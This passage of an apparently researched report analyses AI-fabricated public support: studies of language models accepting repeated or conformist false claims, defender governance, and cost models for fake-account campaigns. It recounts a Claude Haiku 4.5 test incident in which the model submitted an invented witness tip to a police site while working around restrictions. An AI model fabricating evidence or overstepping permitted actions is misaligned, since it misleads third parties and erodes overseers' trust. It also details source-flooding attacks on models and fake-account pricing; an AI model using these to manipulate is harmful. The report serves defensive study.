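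In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of cases and debunked them in 48%, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. These questions targeted known falsehoods, so the error rate on ordinary questions would be lower. Researchers from Manchester and Bern got less alarming results that autumn. But the problem persisted in July 2026, when Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were citing propaganda from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions.

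Those cases involve false facts, but the same method could plant false evidence of popularity. If forty websites report widespread opposition to a bill, an AI checking whether the opposition is genuine could find all forty and treat them as confirmation.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. It gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge each claim only by the news reports supplied with it. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

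| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, but it accepted every claim when the reports used different words and had no note. A fabricator with a language model would reword the reports in the same way. When the reworded reports came with a note that they were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims.

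Newer models also tend to follow a group. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about 32% of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted the experiment for six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models chose a word to complete a sentence, first alone and then after seeing the choices of up to ten invented participants.

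When all ten participants chose a word that the model sometimes used, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for a word with a similar meaning that the model had never offered, and there was no shift for a word with a very different meaning. Five participants had almost as much effect as ten. Choosing between synonyms is partly a matter of taste, so the results may not carry over to questions of fact. But they suggest that a fabricator might do better with a few voices making a plausible claim than with hundreds making an absurd one.

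A model's answers to factual questions can shift too. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open-weight models that four other models all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned 23% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71% on a test of factual recall.

The strongest published method of telling models to resist the group preserved 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on the multiple-choice test, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the group was right. Asking the models to reason first improved both figures, but only in subjects where they could work out the answer themselves. A defender can't work out from first principles whether 500 strangers exist, so it probably can't rely on reasoning alone.

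Better evidence should help more. When Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, phi4 accepted 57–67% of them. Showing it only one report from each group of detected copies reduced that rate to 9% for plain copies and 14% for reworded ones, but only to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle in a judging prompt that counts separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews or measurements, rather than different websites.

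Metales and colleagues had no solution for sources that coordinate on a false claim without copying each other, which is how a well-run swarm works. Training may reduce a model's bias toward repeated claims but seems unlikely to remove it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that 13 open-weight models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals, until the individuals' version was repeated. Extra training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79%.

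### The Philadelphia false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was being tested on example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect.

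The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. That matters for judging the model's motives, but Claude still invented a witness, much as someone faking support invents a supporter. The tip gave a false impression, so an honest AI would not have sent it.

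The incident shows that an AI's honesty has to be tested in the setting where it will work. One incident can't show how often such things happen, though, and a defender would probably use a stronger model with stricter instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that most of the incidents Anthropic disclosed involved Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task. An AI interviewer that can't reach a commenter might likewise invent an answer to finish its audit. Its operator could test for this by including some disconnected phone numbers and checking that the AI reports no answer from them. The operator should also keep recordings and require human approval before the AI sends anything to an outside body.

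### Who should run the defender?

An AI that never invents evidence can still serve its operator's interests if the operator decides which campaigns it investigates. Social platforms have the best data, but fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to act when manipulation drives users away, but to keep it at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. An AI company has a different conflict of interest, since exposing a campaign may mean admitting that its own model wrote the posts.

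A government could force platforms to hand over data, but it could also label its critics fake. Schroeder and colleagues consider state-approved tools for intervening in speech inherently political, and warn that officials could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. An agency auditing comments on its own proposal has a similar conflict of interest, because it may prefer to find that the opposition is fake.

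One proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would set common standards of evidence, give approved researchers protected access to data, and publish verified incident reports. Regulators could use those reports to decide on penalties. An impartial international body could investigate severe cases that cross borders.

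This would separate the investigator from whoever imposes the punishment, and several members could check the same case. But an observatory independent of governments and platforms would have little power over them. It would need data that platforms control, and its funders could still influence which cases it chose. Schroeder and colleagues want policymakers to encourage access for independent researchers or, where appropriate, provide incentives for it. To make platforms comply with detection rules, they suggest financial pressure, such as removal from advertising markets or app stores.

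### What would earn trust

The defender should publish its criteria before it investigates anyone, so that it can't change them to suit a particular target. For each finding, it should release enough evidence for others to repeat the analysis. Gallwitz and Kreil could correct the vaccine study only because its authors shared their list of accounts. They recommend ignoring claims about bots if no such list is provided.

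Publishing a list also exposes everyone on it, including people the defender has wrongly accused. It would be better to give the full list to independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the method, the totals and examples that don't identify anyone. Fabricators could use the defender's exact thresholds to stay just below them, so it can keep those private as long as outside auditors can see them.

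The defender should measure a detector's error rates on the kind of people under investigation. A detector tested on English-speaking professionals may do much worse on migrants writing in a second language. If it flags none of 300 randomly chosen genuine accounts from the relevant group, its false positive rate for that group is probably below 1%. The defender should also check a random sample of the detector's flags, which directly estimates the share that are correct at the actual base rate of fake accounts.

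To test for political bias, Forethought suggests "flip tests", which swap the organisation or ideology in otherwise identical cases. Suppose an auditor gives the defender 500 case files twice, swapping the party names the second time, and 60 verdicts change. Without bias, about 30 of the changes should favour each party. If 45 favour one, the difference is too large to put down to chance.

A detector can pass this test and still be biased against one side. Two of the TeleTwin detectors flagged some political camps far more often than others, although they measured only message similarity. An auditor should therefore also compare false positive rates among genuine supporters of each side.

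Forethought's proposal also includes tests of calibration, which measure whether stated probabilities match results. If a defender is 90% sure that each of 100 groups is fake, about 90 should prove to be. A common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means fake and 0 means genuine. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a correct accusation and 0.81 for a false one. A defender that always answered 50% would get 0.25 every time, so this scoring heavily penalizes unjustified certainty without rewarding a defender that never commits itself.

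People the defender accuses need to be told in time to reply. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. A human who did not make the original decision should review the appeal, and appellants should not have to reveal their names publicly. A personhood credential, for instance, would let them remain anonymous. Successful appeals will understate the error rate, because many people won't notice the accusation or won't bother to contest it.

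None of this will persuade everyone. Forethought expects unreliable sources to attack tools that rate them badly, and perhaps to create rival tools. A fabricator could build a "defender" that declares its opponents' support fake. Observers could tell it from an honest defender by checking whether each publishes its failures and has ever cleared a campaign its funders dislike.

### What honesty rules out

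An honest AI can't join a private chat group as an invented activist, pose as a customer to learn what fake support costs, or bluff a suspect about what evidence it has. It will therefore miss some evidence. A campaign may recruit people, discuss its client and hand out instructions only in private, where an undercover investigator could learn about it before any fake comment appears. Public data often can't replace what the investigator would learn, especially about who paid.

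The defender can still read public posts, ask questions under its own name and analyse documents that courts or agencies obtain. It can also practise on simulated swarms, which deceives nobody because no real people are involved. Schroeder and colleagues recommend such simulations, and they also want evidence from investigative journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers to supplement technical signals. An insider may know more about the sponsor than an undercover persona could learn, and is more likely to approach a defender with a record of keeping its word.

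Placing fifty undercover personas in a campaign's online community would also add fifty fake members to the crowd the defender is trying to assess, and another defender might count them as part of the fraud. If the campaign discovered them, it could dismiss real evidence as a set-up.

Human reporters sometimes go undercover, following their own ethical rules. An honest AI could analyse their findings as long as it discloses how the reporters obtained them. It should not ask reporters to deceive people, since that would only move the deception to someone else.

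## Does defence cost as little as fabrication?

Defence usually costs more than fabrication. In the example below, 20,000 fake messages cost a fabricator two or three thousand dollars, and the defender spends roughly ten times as much to find them, check the findings and trace the sponsor. The ratio improves for the defender as campaigns grow, because much of the cost of defence is fixed.

### What each side pays for

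A fabricator pays for identities, their upkeep and messages:

fabricator's cost = *a*(*v* + *u*) + *mc* + *K*

Here *a* is the number of fake identities, *v* is the cost of creating each one and *u* is the cost of keeping it in use. The campaign sends *m* messages, which cost *c* each to write, and *K* is the cost of planning and running the campaign.

The defender's costs are more varied:

defender's cost = *Ts* + *xj* + *wr* + *hk* + *L*

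The forum has *T* messages, genuine and fake, and screening each one costs *s*. Investigating *x* flagged accounts costs *j* each. The defender wrongly accuses *w* genuine people and spends *r* correcting each mistake. If the forum requires credentials, *h* honest people need one, at a cost of *k* each. Tracing the sponsor costs *L*. Few defenders pay for all of these measures at once.

When a campaign doubles in size, the fabricator pays twice as much for identities and messages. The defender's screening bill rises only by the cost of reading the extra fakes, which may be a tiny part of a large platform's traffic. The number of true flags doubles, but the number of false flags depends on how many genuine people there are, as does the cost of credentials. The defender therefore pays much of its bill even when nobody attacks.

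### The price of a fake account

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so a fake account needs a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms.

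According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying an account cost an average of $0.08 on Meta, $0.10 on X and Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and LinkedIn, and $0.12 on Amazon. Prices varied more by country than by platform. The average across platforms was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and require photo ID to buy, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain.

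When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, then at $0.08 per attempt and a 21% success rate, each successful verification costs about $0.38.

The researchers also examined prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a fabricator needs local ones, whereas a Facebook account can post about an American election without most users noticing that it was registered in Russia. Japan's high prices therefore protect Japanese users mainly on services that show where an account comes from. Even on WhatsApp, the 15% rise is a small obstacle, because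 at the average price of $1.02 it adds about $300 to the cost of 2,000 accounts.

Upkeep includes replacing the accounts that platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes an experiment in which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought fake engagement on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it. Five weeks later, an average of 50.4% of the accounts had gone, up from 13% in 2024. The share varied widely by platform, from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte and 82% on X to 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok.

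Removal often came too late to undo the fake engagement. On VKontakte, 70% of it was still visible after four weeks, even though nearly all the accounts behind it had disappeared. A fabricator who needs a fake crowd for only a few days may not have to replace any accounts.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret rising account prices partly as a sign of stronger platform defences. Defenders should be careful with that reading, because the Cambridge results show that demand before an election can also raise prices. Ready-made engagement remains very cheap. In one part of the NATO experiment, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 euro cents each.

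### The price of a fake message

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) presents the first detailed model of how much money language models could save propagandists. The model uses reported wages and quotas at Russian "troll farms", where people write posts for pay. Workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost $0.44 on average.

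Musser assumed that most campaigns would still pay someone to check a model's drafts. A draft would then cost less than a post written from scratch if:

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

In this formula, *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and *α* is how many times faster that person can review a draft than write one. *IC* is the price of running the model once, and *p* is the share of drafts good enough to use. With *α* between 2 and 10, a model saved money if at least about 25% of its drafts were usable.

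Model prices have since fallen so far that the reviewer accounts for almost the whole cost. GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced model, costs $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table applies these prices to the 40-token posts in Musser's model, counting every draft as usable and leaving out the cost of the prompt.

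| How the post is written | Cost per post | 20,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | $8,800 |
| A model drafts it and a person checks it | $0.09 | About $1,800 |
| GPT-4 at 2023 prices, unchecked | $0.0024 | $48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, unchecked | $0.0016 | $32 |
| GPT-6 Luna, unchecked | $0.00002 | $0.40 |

In 2023, Musser thought that full automation was unlikely in most campaigns because quality mattered too much. A fabricator who now trusts the model to work without human review saves far more by dismissing the reviewer than by choosing a cheaper model. Musser also noted that maintaining many accounts often costs more than producing their posts. Because messages are now so cheap, accounts and staff make up nearly all of a fabricator's costs.

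### The price of screening

The defender has to read genuine messages as well as fake ones. Forethought estimates a cost of $0.01 to $0.10 per post, assuming about 1,000 output tokens. That token count is a very rough guess, but 100 is probably too low and 10,000 is probably too high.

If *b* is the share of posts that are fake, then even a perfect detector costs:

screening cost per fake found = *s* / *b*

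If 1% of posts are fake, finding one takes about 100 checks, which cost between $1 and $10 at Forethought's prices. At the prices in the table above, a 1,000-token check costs $0.0005 with GPT-6 Luna and $0.04 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so finding one fake costs $0.05 or $4. Writing a 200-token fake comment with Luna costs about $0.00015, including a 500-token prompt. Even if both sides use Luna, the defender spends more than 300 times as much on AI per fake as the fabricator.

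But reading every post with the best model is wasteful. Suppose Luna reads everything first, catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine posts, and Astra then reads only the flagged posts. If 1% of posts are fake, Astra reads about 3% of the traffic, and the total cost falls from $4 to about $0.17 per fake. Coordination checks can be even cheaper if the software doesn't compare every pair of accounts.

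A defender can also concentrate on widely seen posts, which works well for a single viral claim. But a fabricated crowd may consist of hundreds of replies, each read by few people, and a defender that ignored little-read posts would miss most of them.

### A campaign of 20,000 messages

The cost of defence depends on where the messages appear, so the example covers two settings. On a social platform, 2,000 fake accounts post ten messages each over five weeks. That is 1% of the platform's 200,000 accounts and 1% of its 2 million posts. On an agency's docket, 20,000 fake comments arrive under different names alongside 10,000 genuine ones. Commenters need only a name and address, not an account.

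An asterisk marks an assumed price or number of hours. The other prices come from the sources above, and the error rates come from the screening example.

| | Social platform | Agency docket |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricator** | | |
| Identities | 2,000 accounts and 1,000 replacements at $0.10: $300 | 20,000 names at $0.01\*: $200 |
| Upkeep | $0.50 per account\*: $1,000 | None |
| Messages, using Luna | $3 | $3 |
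| Operator's time | 40 hours at $50\*: $2,000 | 40 hours at $50\*: $2,000 |
| **Total** | **About $3,300** | **About $2,200** |
| **Defender** | | |
| Screening | Luna, then Astra: $3,300 | Astra reads everything: $1,200 |
| Checking | 300 suspended accounts at $5\*: $1,500 | Sample audit, 380 answers at $25\*: $9,500 |
| Correcting mistakes | 79 people at $50\*: $4,000 | None, since the audit excludes nobody |
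| Tracing the sponsor | 200 hours at $100\*: $20,000 | 200 hours at $100\*: $20,000 |
| **Total** | **About $28,800** | **About $30,700** |

The platform spends nearly nine times as much as the fabricator, and the agency about 14 times as much. If neither tries to find the sponsor, the ratios fall to about three and five.

Screening the docket is cheap because two-thirds of the comments are fake, so the agency spends little on reading genuine ones. A platform has to search a far larger crowd to find the same number of fakes. The agency's main expense is getting people to answer, and the $25 assumed here would have to cover repeated calls and letters.

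The figure for correcting mistakes is the least certain. It assumes that Astra reviews the flagged accounts with the same error rates as Luna but makes unrelated mistakes. Under that assumption, 79 genuine people stay suspended. If Astra repeats 60% of Luna's false accusations, the platform suspends 2,376 genuine people, and correcting those errors costs about $119,000, more than everything else in the column combined. The $50 allowed for each correction also doesn't compensate anyone who missed the chance to speak before a vote.

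### Which costs grow with the attack

Suppose the fabricator sends 200,000 messages instead of 20,000, using ten times as many accounts or names but no more of the operator's time.

| | Fabricator's cost | Defender's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, 20,000 messages | $3,300 | $28,800 | 8.7 |
| Platform, 200,000 messages | $15,000 | $35,700 | 2.4 |
| Docket, 20,000 messages | $2,200 | $30,700 | 14 |
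| Docket, 200,000 messages | $4,000 | $38,000 | 9.4 |

The platform's costs rise by about a quarter, while the fabricator's more than quadruple. A campaign of only 2,000 messages would still cost the platform about $28,000. The cost comparison therefore favours fabricators who run small campaigns, and a small campaign may be enough to impress one county board.

The defender can change these ratios by choosing a different method. The work of screening grows with all traffic, genuine comments included, and continues whether or not anybody attacks. A sample audit needs about 380 answers for either docket. An agency can also wait to run one until a suspicious wave of comments arrives, so it spends nothing on audits in the months without one.

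Each honest person who needs a credential adds to the cost. Assuming it costs $5 to enrol each resident, a city of a million people pays $5 million up front. Spread over 500 consultations, that is $10,000 each, about the price of one sample audit. If each resident also spends half an hour enrolling, that adds up to 500,000 hours. Apart from the tiny cost of checking and rejecting fabricated comments, the city pays the same whether a fabricator sends 20,000 or 20 million.

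Sponsor tracing is the largest item in the example, but a defender needs to do it only once per campaign. The same investigation may help in other forums where the sponsor or contractor has worked. Two of the net neutrality contractors, for instance, had also fabricated responses for other clients' campaigns.

### Does cheaper AI favour either side?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

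When the price of AI falls, the ratio of the defender's AI bill to the fabricator's stays the same, since both buy the same product. A defender that uses 1,000 times as much AI as the fabricator will still pay 1,000 times as much for it. But AI is only part of what each side spends, so the lower price could still favour one side.

In the platform example, a 13-fold fall in AI prices would save the defender about $3,100 and the fabricator less than $3. The defender would save more because it uses far more AI. Its total cost would fall by about 11%, and the fabricator's by less than 0.1%. Cheaper screening would also let defenders watch forums that nobody could afford to watch before.

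This calculation assumes that both sides keep buying the same quality of AI. A fabricator can, because a short comment that convinced officials last year will probably convince them this year. A defender may need a better model every time fabricators improve theirs, and the newest models do not get cheaper in the same way. GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens in Musser's 2023 paper, and GPT-6.2 Astra now costs $40 per million output tokens. The price per token of the best available model has therefore fallen by only a third, though the model is far more capable.

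One pattern in Epoch AI's figures also favours the defender. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Models have long been able to write a passable comment, so the price of doing so should now fall relatively slowly. If a new model can detect a kind of campaign that older ones missed, the price of that detection may soon drop steeply. However, the benchmarks behind these figures cover mathematics, science and games, so nobody knows whether detecting fake support follows the same curve.

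Some detection problems may remain unsolved however much a defender spends on better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that a better-resourced defender loses much of its advantage once a field approaches a performance ceiling, and that the outcome then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Detection in short comments may already be near such a ceiling, because even a model ten times as capable has only the same few words to examine.

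The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance between offence and defence unpredictably. For example, a public detector lets fabricators test their messages for free before sending them.

Automation could matter more than token prices. The operator's time makes up $2,000 of the fabricator's $3,300 cost on the platform, and an AI agent that ran the accounts without supervision could remove most of that $2,000. The defender's largest cost is tracing the sponsor, and an agent can take over only some of that work.

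### Costs that do not fall with AI prices

An AI can draft a subpoena in seconds, but a court still has to approve it, and the company that receives it can object. Faster document review would have shortened New York's net neutrality investigation but would not have forced anyone to hand over the documents.

Access to platform data depends mainly on the platform's permission, and better AI can't restore access once a platform withdraws it. A platform could quickly cut outside researchers' costs by sharing more data, or make their work impossible by sharing none.

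Sellers of fake engagement deliberately make payments hard to follow, usually by taking cryptocurrency and passing it through services that mix many customers' funds. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could reliably trace only four of their own ten payments from start to finish, even though they knew when and how much they had paid. An investigator who starts from a suspicious comment doesn't have that information. The researchers recommend working more closely with financial intelligence units, the government bodies that analyse suspicious payments.

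Human judgement also remains expensive. Somebody has to take responsibility for a serious accusation and answer appeals from people who were wrongly accused, and an agency has to decide what to do about the findings. Forethought estimates that assessing one public figure's track record costs between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on depth, but that covers only the AI.

The fabricator also has costs that better language models don't reduce, such as SIM cards. A phone number that a platform can't easily distinguish from an ordinary customer's requires a physical SIM or a conventional carrier's eSIM, and large vendors need banks of phones to use them. If all the platform accounts in the example cost $4.93 each, the average in Japan, the fabricator's bill would rise from $3,300 to about $17,800. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge index could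 show whether it raises prices.

Regulation in one country has limits, though. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but some vendors in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Cheaper AI lets both sides do more for the same money, which has much the same effect as a larger budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that in many conflicts, growth in both sides' resources first helps the attacker and then the defender.

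Their simplest example is a wall along a border. A wall covering half the border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it, so one covering the whole border is much more than twice as good. When spending is low, each side covers only part of the ground and the attacker can exploit the gaps. The defender closes those gaps when spending is high.

They give a formula for software flaws that also fits a simple contest over public dockets. Suppose there are *N* dockets, the fabricator attacks *A* of them and the defender audits *D*, and each side chooses at random without knowing the other's choice:

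expected successes = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

| Dockets each side covers, out of ten | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the fabricator knows in advance which five dockets the defender will audit, it can attack the other five and succeed every time. Keeping the choice secret cuts the fabricator's successes in half. An agency should therefore announce that it audits dockets at random, but not reveal which ones.

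Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully protecting a point must stop an attack there. The defender must have enough resources to fully protect every point. At lower spending, some gaps must remain. And the attacker must gain little if it fails at every point.

Sample audits of dockets come close to meeting these conditions. The number of dockets is finite, and a thorough audit can show that a count is unreliable, however large the count is. At $9,500 each, auditing 1,000 dockets a year would cost $9.5 million. Audits are less effective where officials ignore the results or many people don't answer.

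Screening individual messages looks more like missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe treat as an exception. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. A detector that catches 95% of fakes lets through 1,000 of 20,000 messages and 10,000 of 200,000. If there were also 10,000 genuine comments, fakes would make up 9% of the total in the smaller attack and 50% in the larger one. More spending by both sides can favour the fabricator indefinitely, unless the defender can also recognise the campaign as a whole.

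These models have only one round and leave out much of what real opponents do. They still suggest that a defender should fund methods that can cover an entire forum, such as audits and credentials, before slightly better message detectors.

Coverage will also be uneven. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that in cybersecurity, large technology companies pay for the best defences and some of the benefit reaches their customers, but many organisations have enough software of their own to need further investment. Similarly, a township council that receives comments by email gains little from a detector inside X, and it may have nobody on its staff who could run one.

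### One exposure against many forums

A fabricator can choose the weakest forum, while the defender has to protect all of them. But if a fabricator reuses accounts, websites or contractors, one mistake can expose everything connected to it. The fox8 operator's 1,140 accounts were exposed because some of them posted ChatGPT's refusals.

The formula for finding at least one fake in a random sample also gives the chance that at least one account in a network is exposed. If each of 2,000 connected accounts has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making a mistake that reveals it as fake, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. If any such mistake exposes the whole network, the fabricator loses about 1,730 accounts on average. Splitting the accounts into 20 unconnected groups of 100 reduces each group's risk to 9.5% and the average total loss to 190 accounts. But each group then needs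 its own websites, payments and phone numbers, and the groups can't support each other's posts without creating a connection.

This is the defender's best way to cope with having too many forums to watch, but it works only if somebody follows the connections, and platforms often don't. In the NATO experiment, TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers reported but left similar activity on posts they had not reported. It treated the report as a complaint about particular posts rather than a lead to the seller behind them.

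Losing accounts may not hurt the fabricator much either, since replacing all 2,000 at $0.10 each costs $200. Exposure does more damage when it affects something expensive or hard to replace, such as a vendor, a contractor's reputation or a sponsor's name. One Russia-based seller in the NATO study received about $265,000 in two years, and one in Britain about $124,000. Businesses of that size might not survive a large fine or the loss of their payment services, though others could take their place.

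Exposing a campaign is more useful when the evidence is shared. If ten agencies each spend $20,000 tracing the same contractor, nine of them waste their money. A shared register of confirmed campaigns, with the phone numbers, templates and payment details behind them, would let each agency build on what the others had found.

### Making fabrication unprofitable

A defender does not have to match a fabricator's spending or catch every fake. Schroeder and colleagues say technical defences should aim to make attacks more complex and resource-intensive, and discovery more likely and more damaging to the attacker, rather than to prevent every attack. They call defence a persistent arms race and expect attackers to adapt, for example by imitating the patterns of real grassroots movements.

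A fabricator who cares only about money will go ahead if:

*P*·*V* > *C* + *Q*·*F*

*V* is the value of a favourable decision, *P* is how much the fake support raises the chance of getting it, and *C* is the campaign's cost. *Q* is the chance of punishment, and *F* is the size of the penalty.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million if an agency dropped a rule, and 20,000 fake comments raise the chance of that by one percentage point. The comments are worth $100,000 to the company and cost about $2,200. If they cost ten times as much, the company would still expect a large profit. If an audit before the vote reduced their effect to a hundredth of a percentage point, they would be worth $1,000, less than they cost. A 10% chance of a $1 million penalty would also remove the expected profit.

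Raising the price of fake support is therefore more useful against people with little to gain, such as someone who promotes a minor product or harasses a local opponent. Against a sponsor with millions at stake, making the fake support useless or punishing the sponsor is better. In the net neutrality case, the contractors paid penalties but the broadband companies paid none, so the penalties hardly changed what the sponsors stood to gain or lose.

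AI companies can raise fabricators' costs by closing their accounts. Musser assumed that each closure would cost a propagandist between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. A company that detects one output in 1,000 would add about $137 to the cost of a 20,000-message campaign. Detecting one in ten would add nearly $14,000, far more than the rest of the campaign costs. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Musser worked, published a summary in which Musser calls detection at that rate extremely hard to achieve in practice.

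Even good detection by AI companies has a limited effect, because the fabricator can switch to an open-weight model. In Musser's model, if the open model is 90% as reliable as the commercial one, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, compared with as much as $3.5 million if no open model is available. A fabricator who leaves a monitored service loses only some output quality, and for short comments that loss may now be close to zero.

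Some fabricators don't seek a profit. A government that wants to confuse a rival's public may accept a loss on every campaign, and courts may be unable to fine its agents. The inequality still applies if *V* includes political gains, but a defender can't easily estimate them. Making fake support useless works against both kinds of fabricator, since neither gains anything from support that officials don't count.
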